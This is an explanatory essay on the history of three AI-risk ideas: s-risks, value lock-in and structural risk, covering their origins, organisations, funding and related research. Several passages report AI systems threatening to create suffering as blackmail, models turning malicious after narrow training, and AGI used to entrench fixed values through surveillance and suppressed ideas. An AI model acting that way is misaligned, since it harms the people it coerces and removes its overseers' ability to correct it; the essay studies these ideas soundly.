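David Althaus and Lukas Gloor published *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* on the institute's website in September 2016. In a footnote they write that Tomasik "essentially coined the term". This is true of the long phrase, since it is nearly the title of his essay, but the abbreviation "s-risk" seems to be theirs. Although they edited the essay until 2019, its definition of "s-risks" was there by 2017, when Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* quoted it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's own history also dates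 the term to 2016, but credits the organisation rather than any individual.

Two works from 2017 spread the term further. In June, Max Daniel, who worked at the institute, gave an introductory talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston and published his notes as *S-risks* (2017). In December, Sotala and Gloor brought the term into an academic journal, *Informatica*, with *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017).

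### What counts as an s-risk

The original definition of s-risk covered any event that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has ever existed on Earth. Taken literally, this includes a galaxy full of happy people who get occasional headaches, because enough headaches would outweigh all the suffering in history, yet few people would want to prevent that future.

In 2019 the institute therefore redefined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. This expected total includes only suffering that people today could affect. Otherwise, suffering in unreachable parts of the universe might make every avoidable disaster look insignificant.

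The comparison makes the category relevant to practical decisions, because anyone who mainly wants to reduce suffering has a reason to care about an event that would greatly change how much suffering to expect. The headaches don't count as an s-risk as long as much worse things might happen.

The drawback is that one event's status depends on what researchers believe about other events. Suppose they expect 20 units of future suffering, and some event would cause 100, so it clearly qualifies as an s-risk. Then they discover a 10% chance of a different event that would cause 100,000 units. The expected total rises to about 10,000, and 100 units is now only 1% of that. The first event may no longer count as an s-risk, although it is as bad and as likely as before.

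Writers also disagree about how s-risk relates to existential risk. Daniel called s-risks "the worst existential risks" because they combine the widest scope with the greatest severity. Althaus and Gloor distinguish the two. They imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, which would be an s-risk even though humanity would keep nearly all of its potential. An Alignment Forum page mentions a rival term, "hyperexistential risk", for fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. 80,000 Hours' *'S-risks'*, a career profile, notes that people often use "s-risks" to mean outcomes worse than extinction. Two people who give different probabilities for s-risks may therefore have different events in mind.

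### How suffering on that scale could come about

Daniel's talk opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta is an upload, a human mind running on a computer, and she refuses to manage the smart home of the person who owns her. An operator called Matt speeds up her sense of time, so she experiences months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt takes no pleasure in this and only wants her to obey. Daniel uses the story to show that terrible suffering can happen without anyone valuing it for its own sake.

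Conflict between powerful AI systems could cause suffering. Suppose two systems want the same resources, and only one of them cares about suffering. The other can threaten to create suffering unless it gets its way, and it may have to carry out some threats to keep them credible. Even if both sides dislike suffering, they may end up causing it, as armies do in most wars. One proposed defence is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", making it care about some harmless event as much as it cares about real suffering, so that a blackmailer would threaten the harmless event instead.

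A sadistic or fanatical person might gain control of advanced AI, or an AI might become spiteful during training. In 2017 Daniel considered evil intent a tiny part of the problem. Others at the institute came to take the risk more seriously, and in 2020 Althaus and Baumann wrote an essay on how to keep malevolent people out of power.

An AI that is indifferent to suffering might create artificial minds that suffer if they helped it reach some other goal. In Daniel's example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips runs worker programs that learn through something like pain, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate. People might also create suffering minds by accident. The first artificial minds able to suffer may have no way to tell us, and we might make millions of copies before anyone noticed. Althaus and Gloor compare this to evolution, which has no goals but has produced a great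 deal of misery among wild animals.

### The case for giving s-risks priority

A sound case for working on s-risks has to show that suffering carries great moral weight, that s-risks are reasonably probable, and that people today can do something about them. Daniel warns against arguing that people should work on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks, since a terrible event may be too unlikely, or too hard to prevent, to be worth anyone's career.

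#### The weight of suffering

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets. Each ticket is a possible future, and some of the futures are dreadful. On their account, preventing extinction does good only if

expected future happiness ÷ expected future suffering > exchange rate,

where the exchange rate is the amount of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. Suppose the future will contain 100 times as much happiness as suffering. Someone with an exchange rate of 10 should want to secure it. Someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 should put their effort into making the future less bad.

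Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times more happiness than suffering in the future, which would make survival worth securing at either exchange rate. Althaus and Gloor consider this overconfident, because nobody understands the distant future well enough to make such a lopsided forecast and because technology has so far made life worse for farm animals. They still expect more happiness than suffering if the two count equally. The case for putting s-risks first therefore depends a good deal on giving suffering extra weight, which many people don't do.

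They reply that someone unsure about ethics should give several moral views votes, as in a parliament, and that reducing suffering would get many of them. This is a good reason to spend something on s-risks, but it doesn't show that they should take priority over extinction risks.

#### Probability

Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction risks, and Daniel argues that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. Daniel points out that people who worry about AI already expect superintelligence and take artificial minds seriously, and that an s-risk would require no further technology.

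Althaus and Gloor add that astronomical suffering could be likely even if each route to it is unlikely. If there are 20 independent routes and each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. But the routes aren't independent, because most of them require artificial minds that can suffer. If the chance that such minds are possible is only 10%, the chance that any of those routes happens is at most 10%, however many there are. People who look for ways the future could be horrible will also find more of them than people who don't.

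80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction, though no available evidence can settle the question. One reason for optimism is that living things generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. But slavery and factory farming show that people will tolerate enormous suffering when they benefit from it.

The answer also affects another objection, that worrying about s-risks resembles Pascal's wager, the religious forerunner of Pascal's mugging, with hell as the threat. Daniel replies that the worry about s-risks comes from science and that the probability isn't tiny. That is a good reply if he is right about the probability. If 80,000 Hours is right, the argument for worrying relies more on the size of the stakes, and the comparison becomes harder to dismiss.

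#### Tractability

Althaus and Gloor think it may be easier to avoid the worst futures than to achieve the best, since a utopia requires getting nearly everything right. Daniel gives the example of an AI that shuts itself down after 1,000 years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would end any suffering the AI was causing.

This is the weakest of the premises. To prevent an s-risk, researchers have to predict how AI systems will behave in a world those systems have already transformed. Well-meant work may also backfire. An AI that almost shares human values might create many minds and treat some of them badly, while one with entirely alien values might never create them. Althaus and Gloor themselves suggest that disaster shelters could save humanity but leave the survivors to rebuild with worse values. The best reply is that an AI may keep its initial goals as circumstances change,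 so influence over those goals could last, but researchers would still have to know which goals are safe.

### A field of fewer than fifty people

Daniel also asked whether s-risks were "too weird" to attract support. He pointed out that people had ridiculed the danger from superintelligent AI ten years earlier, but by 2017 Bill Gates was endorsing a book about it. The comparison was reasonable, but warnings about extinction from AI have since reached heads of government, and the term "s-risk" has not.

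Althaus and Gloor suggested some reasons for the neglect of s-risks in 2016. People avoid thinking about extreme suffering, and thinking about it every day can be depressing. Anyone who wants to live, or wants their children to live, has a selfish reason to prevent extinction, but the victims of an s-risk may be strange minds in the distant future who arouse little empathy.

Citations are a poor measure of traction here because most of the founding texts are web pages. The paper by Sotala and Gloor is the exception. By January 2025 the philosophy repository PhilArchive had recorded 723 downloads of it in seven years. The previous six months accounted for 110 of these, about twice the average rate, so the paper had not been forgotten. Neighbouring organisations also showed some early interest. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute devoted a full podcast episode to the subject, *Astronomical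 Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*.

The clearest sign of recognition came in September 2022, when 80,000 Hours published a profile of s-risks by Benjamin Hilton, who estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on them. The organisation "sometimes" recommends the problem and, according to the EA Forum's *S-risk* page, rated it that year as a potential top priority that needed more examination. 80,000 Hours listed s-risks among its "emerging priorities" in November 2026, alongside gradual disempowerment, a term that dates only from 2025. Its archive has 11 items tagged "S-risks", compared with 18 on the moral status of digital minds and 17 on AI-enabled power grabs. Nine of the 11 are podcast episodes, most of them mainly about other topics, such as the character of AI models or the future of democracy.

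In 2016 the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, was the only organisation devoted mainly to s-risks. Ten years later there is one other, the Center for Reducing Suffering, which is funded entirely by individual donors. In *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) it asked for $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff. The two organisations also share people. Baumann, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, and Daniel were both trustees of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2023, according to the latter's accounts (2023).

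The community was small partly by choice. In its review of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that it was careful in how it communicated about s-risks, which limited its outreach. That year its staff had individual contact with more than 150 potential contributors and thought five to ten of them could be really valuable. About 30 people came to its retreat. The staff expected the community's growth to stagnate without broader outreach. A series of posts on conflict between AI systems, written for the Alignment Forum, "didn't get much engagement". Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praised the Center in a testimonial for doing a job nobody else was even trying to do, but complained that it spent effort on obvious dead ends.

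### The Center's money and leadership

The Charity Commission's *Financial history*, from the regulator for England and Wales, shows falling income and rising costs.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38m | £1.72m |
| 2023 | £3.04m | £2.01m |
| 2024 | £2.31m | £2.36m |

The surplus in 2022 is surprising because the Center reported a funding shortfall at the end of that year. It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%, some staff volunteered for pay cuts, and it had enough money for about six months. Both accounts could be right if, for example, large gifts arrived late in the year. By 2024 the surplus was gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for that year assumed spending of £2.26 million in its middle scenario, more than half of it on employees.

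Jesse Clifton stepped down as the Center's executive director in January 2025, and Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over as managing director and research director. Taylor left in August. Cook stayed on, and Niels Warncke now leads the experimental research. *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Cook, 2025) appealed for $400,000 to meet the target budget for 2026. That sum is roughly an eighth of what the Center spent in 2024 and would cover only part of the budget. Most of it would go towards hiring up to four researchers and a community coordinator, who is needed because departures had forced the Center to cut back on community building. People were still interested in the subject, and the summer fellowship received a record number of applications for the four places it filled.

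### The same worries under other names

The Charity Commission's entry for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes research into "the risks and benefits of emerging technologies" and doesn't mention suffering. For several years, the Center has been moving towards subjects that outsiders value. Its parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, planned to take a new name and to focus its 2020 work on a research agenda called "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence".

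The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* went further, devoting most of its planned research effort to "an externally legible empirical agenda" of experiments on language models. The Center reasoned that the most promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider safety community, and that a small charity has to earn a reputation with these groups before it can influence them.

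The Center on Long-Term Risk chose to study personas, the characters that models take on. Its researchers had helped to write the first paper on emergent misalignment, which found that a model trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can become malicious in general. They also led work on "inoculation prompting", in which trainers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have since followed up the work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting helps. The Center studies personas because a malicious AI would be especially dangerous from an s-risk point of view. AI companies have a simpler reason to do so, since they don't want to sell malicious chatbots.

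#### Cooperative AI

The field of cooperative AI addresses the worry about conflict by studying how AI systems with different goals can avoid harmful conflict and reach agreements. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it helped build this field, and the funding history supports this claim. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that later became Polaris Ventures and then Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's prospective trustees included Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired the Center on Long-Term Risk's board in 2022, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which the Swiss nonprofit invested.

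According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page, the nonprofit had about $200 million in assets in 2022 and gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a cooperative AI laboratory led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Caspar Oesterheld, who published early work on cooperation through the Foundational Research Institute, has since written papers with Conitzer.

Some money has come back to the Center through the Cooperative AI Foundation, which awarded Mia Taylor £74,344 to study how models acquire goals such as spite. In related experiments, the Center's researchers have tested whether models trained on zero-sum games become spiteful in other settings.

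The field has since outgrown its first funder. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced a fund worth about three times what the Center spent in 2024. ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The announcement doesn't mention s-risks or suffering. Its four research areas range from test environments to the oversight of deployed agents, and none is specifically about threats or extortion. The foundation's earlier call, *Research Grants 2025*, was closer to the original concern and gave "the most severe kinds of conflict involving AI systems" as an example of what it might fund.

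#### Model welfare

The worry about indifference to artificial minds overlaps with model welfare, also called AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that matter morally and, if so, how people should treat them. Macroscopic Ventures also funds work in this area. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page lists the nonprofit's priorities as conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and AI welfare, which match the three routes to an s-risk almost exactly. The nonprofit gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. Its past recipients include the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Cooperative AI Foundation and New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, which studies the moral status of animals and AI. Macroscopic Ventures says it can spend up to $100 million a year on grants and investments, although that amount also covers animal welfare and AI policy.

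Model welfare is less clearly a product of s-risk research. Philosophers were discussing machine consciousness long before 2016, and someone can object to mistreating a single chatbot today without any view about the far future. Money and shared interests link the two fields, but model welfare would probably exist without the s-risk community. The Cooperative AI Foundation is less likely to have appeared when it did, or in the same form, without that community.

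#### A failed label with partly successful content

The s-risk label has not spread far. After ten years it has two small organisations and one career profile, and even the people closest to it often describe their work in other terms. Funding under the label comes to a few million dollars a year. Counting all work on the three routes would give a total many times larger, but would include recipients who have never considered astronomical suffering.

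The content of s-risk research has done better, though unevenly. The parts that spread also help people with other worries, such as keeping AI agents from fighting or chatbots from turning malicious. A grant for cooperative AI can reduce the chance of conflict without funding research on which conflicts would cause the most suffering. The parts useful mostly to people worried about the worst cases have stayed with the original group. One is the study of "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before, even if the bargaining fails. Another is acausal trade, a form of cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other. The Center hopes to turn its work on bargaining into concrete requests to AI companies in 2026, but much of its research on when to intervene is still unpublished.

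## Value lock-in, from a book chapter to a research topic

Value lock-in means that the values steering the future can no longer change, unlike an s-risk, which is defined by how much suffering a future contains. Writers on existential risk worried about lock-in for years before they settled on a name for it, and one chapter of a 2022 book made the name popular.

### Singletons and permanent dystopias

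Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to block any threat to its supremacy. The agency could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else. Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that a good one could prevent arms races. But a bad one would be very hard to remove. When a state adopts ruinous policies today, rivals overtake it, its people emigrate and reformers can point to a better-run neighbour. A singleton would escape these pressures because it has no rivals or neighbours. With good enough surveillance and mind control, Bostrom wrote, it "might be perpetually stable".

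Toby Ord's *The Precipice* describes several ways a permanent dystopia could arise. A small group might impose it on everyone else, or people might all dislike it but be unable to coordinate a way out. People might also want it because they are mistaken about what is good.

A singleton's values can still change. A world republic, for example, could vote for new ones. In *Value lock-in notes* (July 2021), the physicist Jess Riedel argued that a stable, goal-directed artificial general intelligence (AGI) could instead fix its own goals permanently, and that those goals could then determine much of what happens in the reachable universe.

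### What MacAskill's chapter added

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, published *What We Owe the Future* on August 16, 2022. Its fourth chapter is called "Value Lock-In", but the term was already in use. Two EA Forum posts from late 2021 have "lock-in" in their titles, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, released two months before the book, recommends building AI systems that can do moral philosophy, partly to make value lock-in less dangerous.

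MacAskill also argued from history that rulers have often tried to make their values permanent by destroying the alternatives. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Such victories have had limits, because rulers die, their heirs disagree with them and foreign rivals survive. He argued that AGI could remove these limits, since software doesn't age and can be copied exactly.

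The chapter also gave longtermists a goal besides preventing extinction. A common objection to other long-term projects is that their effects "wash out" over the centuries. If a set of values could last as long as extinction does, influencing those values might matter on a similar scale. MacAskill recommended keeping options open through free speech, political experiments and perhaps international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Like Ord, he wanted humanity to hold a long reflection, perhaps lasting centuries, before doing anything irreversible. He acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", because preventing a worse kind of lock-in would require making some institutions permanent.

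### The argument of "AGI and Lock-in"

The fullest technical case is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman first posted to the EA Forum in October 2022. They consider a feature of the world locked in at a given time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose ten value systems each have a 10% chance of guiding the distant future, and after a war two of them share 99% of the probability. On this definition the war locked in values, even though nobody yet knows which of the two will prevail.

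Ord had described lock-in as a state that is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it raises the question of who is unable to change it. A ruler with complete power could change everything but never want to. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from one that a wise society reached after long thought and is unlikely to change.

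They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and then argue in three steps.

An institution with AGI could preserve its founders' values by storing a whole mind that understands them and consulting it about cases the founders never imagined. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Digital copies decay, but majority voting corrects random errors. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep others around the world and replace any that it lost.

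The institution then needs AI systems that faithfully pursue the stored values. This is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only an easier version of it. The systems would not have to be more capable than humans, and they could be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban competitors.

Even aligned systems might drift as they learn about the world. To prevent this, the institution could restart the original mind for each important decision, brief several copies of it in different ways, and compare their verdicts. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise them. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could stop its systems from ever encountering it. An extremely cautious institution could halt philosophy, or all technological progress.

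**Preventing disruption.** States have mostly fallen to foreign powers, rebellions, succession crises and social changes caused by new technology. An institution that ruled the world with loyal AI would face no foreign powers and would not depend on soldiers who might mutiny. Ageing may matter less than people assume. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which dictators who didn't age would stay in power only four years longer on average. Natural disasters are also a small threat. Ord puts the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and AI systems with their own power supply could survive most events that would starve humans.

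The institution could assign an AI to watch each person if necessary. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person. That is far too much for most of the world, but the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, the annual cost per person would fall to between $292 and $14,600 after a decade.

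Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last steps solid and are less sure about the middle one, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which a completely stagnant society could achieve. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, barring interference from aliens.

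#### What the argument leaves open

These are claims about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues don't say that anyone will build such an institution, that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, or that lock-in would be bad. People might want to make basic human rights or a ban on civilisation-ending weapons permanent. Most people might also reach similar values after enough thought, so Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that the long-term future depends heavily on events today.

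They do give one general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. The yearly chance could instead fall towards zero, but they point out that a world where lock-in was permanently unlikely would already be stable in one respect.

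### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed MacAskill's book on the day it came out. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he agreed that the long-term future matters a great deal, but thought MacAskill had mixed up two processes, even though a remedy for one could make the other worse. An immortal power with fixed values might take over the world and forbid any deviation. Or nobody might take over, and competition would continue until the fittest values became the most common.

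Hanson found the takeover story unconvincing. He argued that immortality wouldn't lead to domination, since many immortal beings could compete with one another, or to stable values. Cities and firms can outlive their members while their values change, and software that could in principle last forever goes out of date. Hanson concluded that MacAskill's argument depended on "foom", a scenario in which one AI improves so fast that it overpowers everyone else. He has long doubted that this will happen. He added that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years.

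*AGI and Lock-in* answers part of this. It accepts the point about aliens and argues that an AI institution might keep its values better than a firm does, because a firm can't bring back its founder to settle disputes. But this reply relies on the middle step of the paper's argument, which the paper presents with the least confidence.

MacAskill's later paper for Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describes routes to lock-in that need no single ruler. It suggests that two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, that people might alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion, and that whoever settles star systems first could keep them forever if they turn out to be easy to defend. These examples weaken Hanson's claim that lock-in requires foom, but they don't show that values would stay fixed. In the last example,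 the same groups would keep their territory, but their values could still change.

MacAskill also argues that a ruler doesn't need a permanent solution at the start. A world government might secure itself for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so reach "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the risk of losing power shrinks at each stage. If the risk stayed at 10% per stage, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and its chances would keep falling towards zero. If the risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting indefinitely would be about 81%.

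Hanson's criticism of the remedies is harder to answer. Any authority strong enough to impose a long reflection, or to stop some countries from outgrowing others, would also be well placed to freeze its own values. In describing his lock-in paradox, MacAskill concedes that some institutions would have to be permanent, but he doesn't explain how to keep them from abusing their position.

### Readers kept the idea and dropped the word

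The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* page listed 83 posts by September 21, 2026. Of the 14 posts from 2022, 12 appeared on or after the book's publication date, which suggests that the book had an effect.

| Year | Posts with the tag | Posts with "lock-in" or "locked-in" in the title |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | 6 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 6 |
| 2023 | 18 | 2 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1 |
| 2025 | 12 | 1 |
| 2026 (to September 21) | 27 | 0 |

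Two people, Vasco Grilo and Jim Buhler, wrote half of the 2023 posts, so that year's total overstates how widespread the interest was. The 27 posts from 2026 came from 19 accounts, although MacAskill and Forethought, the research organisation that publishes his recent work, contributed six of them. Few of the recent titles suggest a separate field. Four of the 2026 posts are about animals, and another four are about coups, dictatorship or the end of democracy. The most popular post that year is about why longtermists are "so much less focused on human extinction these days".

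MacAskill has moved away from the term "lock-in". In the 2025 paper he calls it awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas the central cases involve powerful people who could change course but don't. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily have gone another way and lasts for a good part of civilisation's lifetime. His summary for a wider audience, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, makes the argument without mentioning lock-in. The idea is still central to his thinking, and he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

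### Experiments with chatbots

Machine-learning researchers have taken up the term more readily, but they often use it for problems on a much smaller scale. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that value lock-in is already a pressing concern, because developers train chatbots on people's current preferences and so build in current moral blind spots. It offers tests of whether an AI can follow changing human values, predict how they will change, and avoid distorting them through its influence on users.

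The most direct study of that influence is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025). It appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and its funders included the Cooperative AI Foundation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* hypothesizes that chatbots learn beliefs from people and repeat them to people, who become more confident in them. The next version would then learn from that increased confidence, and the loop would continue until the population settled on false beliefs that evidence could hardly change.

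#### A model of double counting

Qiu and colleagues start with a mathematical model. Each person makes noisy measurements of some unknown quantity and also consults an AI, which learns from everyone's current beliefs. The mistake is that people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they told it. They count their own opinion twice, the AI learns from their increased confidence, and the error grows. The group is certain to end up with a false belief if

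(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where N is the number of people plus the one AI, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Below the threshold, people's own measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth.

The result depends on the AI adding up its users' opinions as though each were new evidence. If it averaged them instead, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. They leave out some forces that would correct errors, such as fact-checking.

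#### Simulated and real users

Next they ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and the authority those people consulted. The debate topics came from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. Opinions on each topic started out widely spread, but by the end nearly everyone had converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened on all four topics and in all eight runs. However, the simulated people received no new evidence from the world, and such evidence might have prevented the convergence.

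Finally, Qiu and colleagues looked at WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real chats between ChatGPT and 167,062 users over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. Over time, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They then checked whether the trend in variety bent suddenly when the site switched to a new version of the model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the new version may be responsible. The trend bent downwards at all three switches for which they had data. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were. All six variants of that test pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one fell just short (p = 0.07).

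Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. The data show what people typed into a chatbot, which may reflect their tasks more than their values. A year of chats also can't show that a change is permanent.

#### Testing parts of the loop

Other studies have examined single links in the loop. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested how easily users can change a model's beliefs. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and Grok 4's political positions shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the other side. In the opposite direction, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to language models shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. In a Google DeepMind experiment,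 *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked chatbots for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated use and less from personalisation. None of these studies tests the whole loop, and the temporary shift in people's priorities is some evidence against lock-in.

The loop may also fail to produce a single consensus. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) argues that models can diverge when people choose them along political lines. Lock-in could then happen separately in each camp, or for each person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in which an assistant matches its user's values so well that the user relies on it increasingly. The assistant then holds the user to preferences they might otherwise have outgrown.

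Double counting at least looks treatable. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to recognise when several reports come from the same observation. After eight rounds of repetition, the models' confidence had drifted 89–91% less than that of models trained without the method. However, the models were given the source of each report, which a chatbot usually lacks.

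### Permanence belongs to other categories too

These experiments give value lock-in a research literature, but they have little to do with the institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had in mind. A count of papers that use the term would combine work on regimes that last a million years with work on whether chatbot users discuss fewer topics over time.

The definition is so broad that this is hard to avoid. Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as a lock-in event because it permanently settles the future. A permanent dictatorship would also qualify, as would an irreversible loss of human influence. People who work on these outcomes already worry about permanence, whether or not they call it lock-in. But the way to prevent each outcome depends on its cause, and stopping a coup takes different skills from keeping chatbots from narrowing public debate. Lock-in is also harder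 to campaign against than extinction or torture, because most people would like to lock in something, such as the abolition of slavery.

Formation Research, a small group devoted to lock-in risk, illustrates the difficulty. Its founder, Alfie Lamerton, was still looking for a cofounder and two researchers when he published *Here Are The Pathways* in 2026. The post lists routes to lock-in that include loss of control, AI-enabled coups, war between great powers, democratic backsliding, power concentration and gradual disempowerment. Most of these have their own specialists, whose work he recommends. A commenter objected that his chart left out the most important route that doesn't involve extinction, in which an AI faithfully follows the wrong values and makes them permanent. Lamerton agreed that it belonged there and said he had covered it in an earlier post.

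## Structural risk and multipolar failure, earlier names for a slow loss of human influence

Gradual disempowerment, one of the routes on Lamerton's chart, got its name from a paper published in January 2025, but the worry is older. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers gave at least six names to harm that builds up without a takeover, as people lose influence through many small steps that each make sense at the time. Many people in AI safety read some of this work, but few adopted the names.

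### Boring apocalypses and structural risk

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complained that research on existential risk looked for single events that could kill everyone. They thought that slower combinations of ordinary problems could be just as deadly, and perhaps more likely. From disaster studies they borrowed the formula

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure,

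where the hazard is the outside danger, vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society succumb to it, and exposure is the contact between the two. Because the terms multiply, halving a society's vulnerability lowers the risk as much as halving the hazard.

Liu and colleagues apply this to AI that falls well short of superintelligence. Better surveillance might help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but a totalitarian regime could use it to choose whom to repress. It might also reveal the nuclear weapons a rival relies on for deterrence. Unemployment and automated propaganda wouldn't be catastrophes themselves, but they could leave countries too distrustful to cooperate against one.

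The University of Copenhagen's research portal lists 16 citations of Liu and colleagues' paper in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Yet the anthology that reprinted the paper in 2024 describes its approach as "now widely adopted". The editors chose the paper, so they aren't neutral, but the approach could be widely adopted despite the few citations, since researchers can study vulnerability and exposure without using the term "boring apocalypse".

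Structural risk had a better start. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed out that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents, and so looked only at the last person or machine in a chain of causes. Their example is the First World War. On one prominent but still debated account, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but they made a large war more likely.

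Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a perspective structural if it assumes that changing one person's behaviour would often leave the danger about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. AI can create structural pressures. If it helps states find each other's nuclear submarines, even a defensive government may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. Competition can also make AI less safe. An Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018 even though its sensors had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

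OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute supported the work, and GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe directed, lists the article among its publications. An introductory course on AI safety included it in its reading list. "Structural" became a familiar third category alongside misuse and accident, but people struggled to say what it covered. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), co-written by Jess Whittlestone, warns in a footnote that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. One of its authors later decided that the category mostly added confusion, since most failures mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives.

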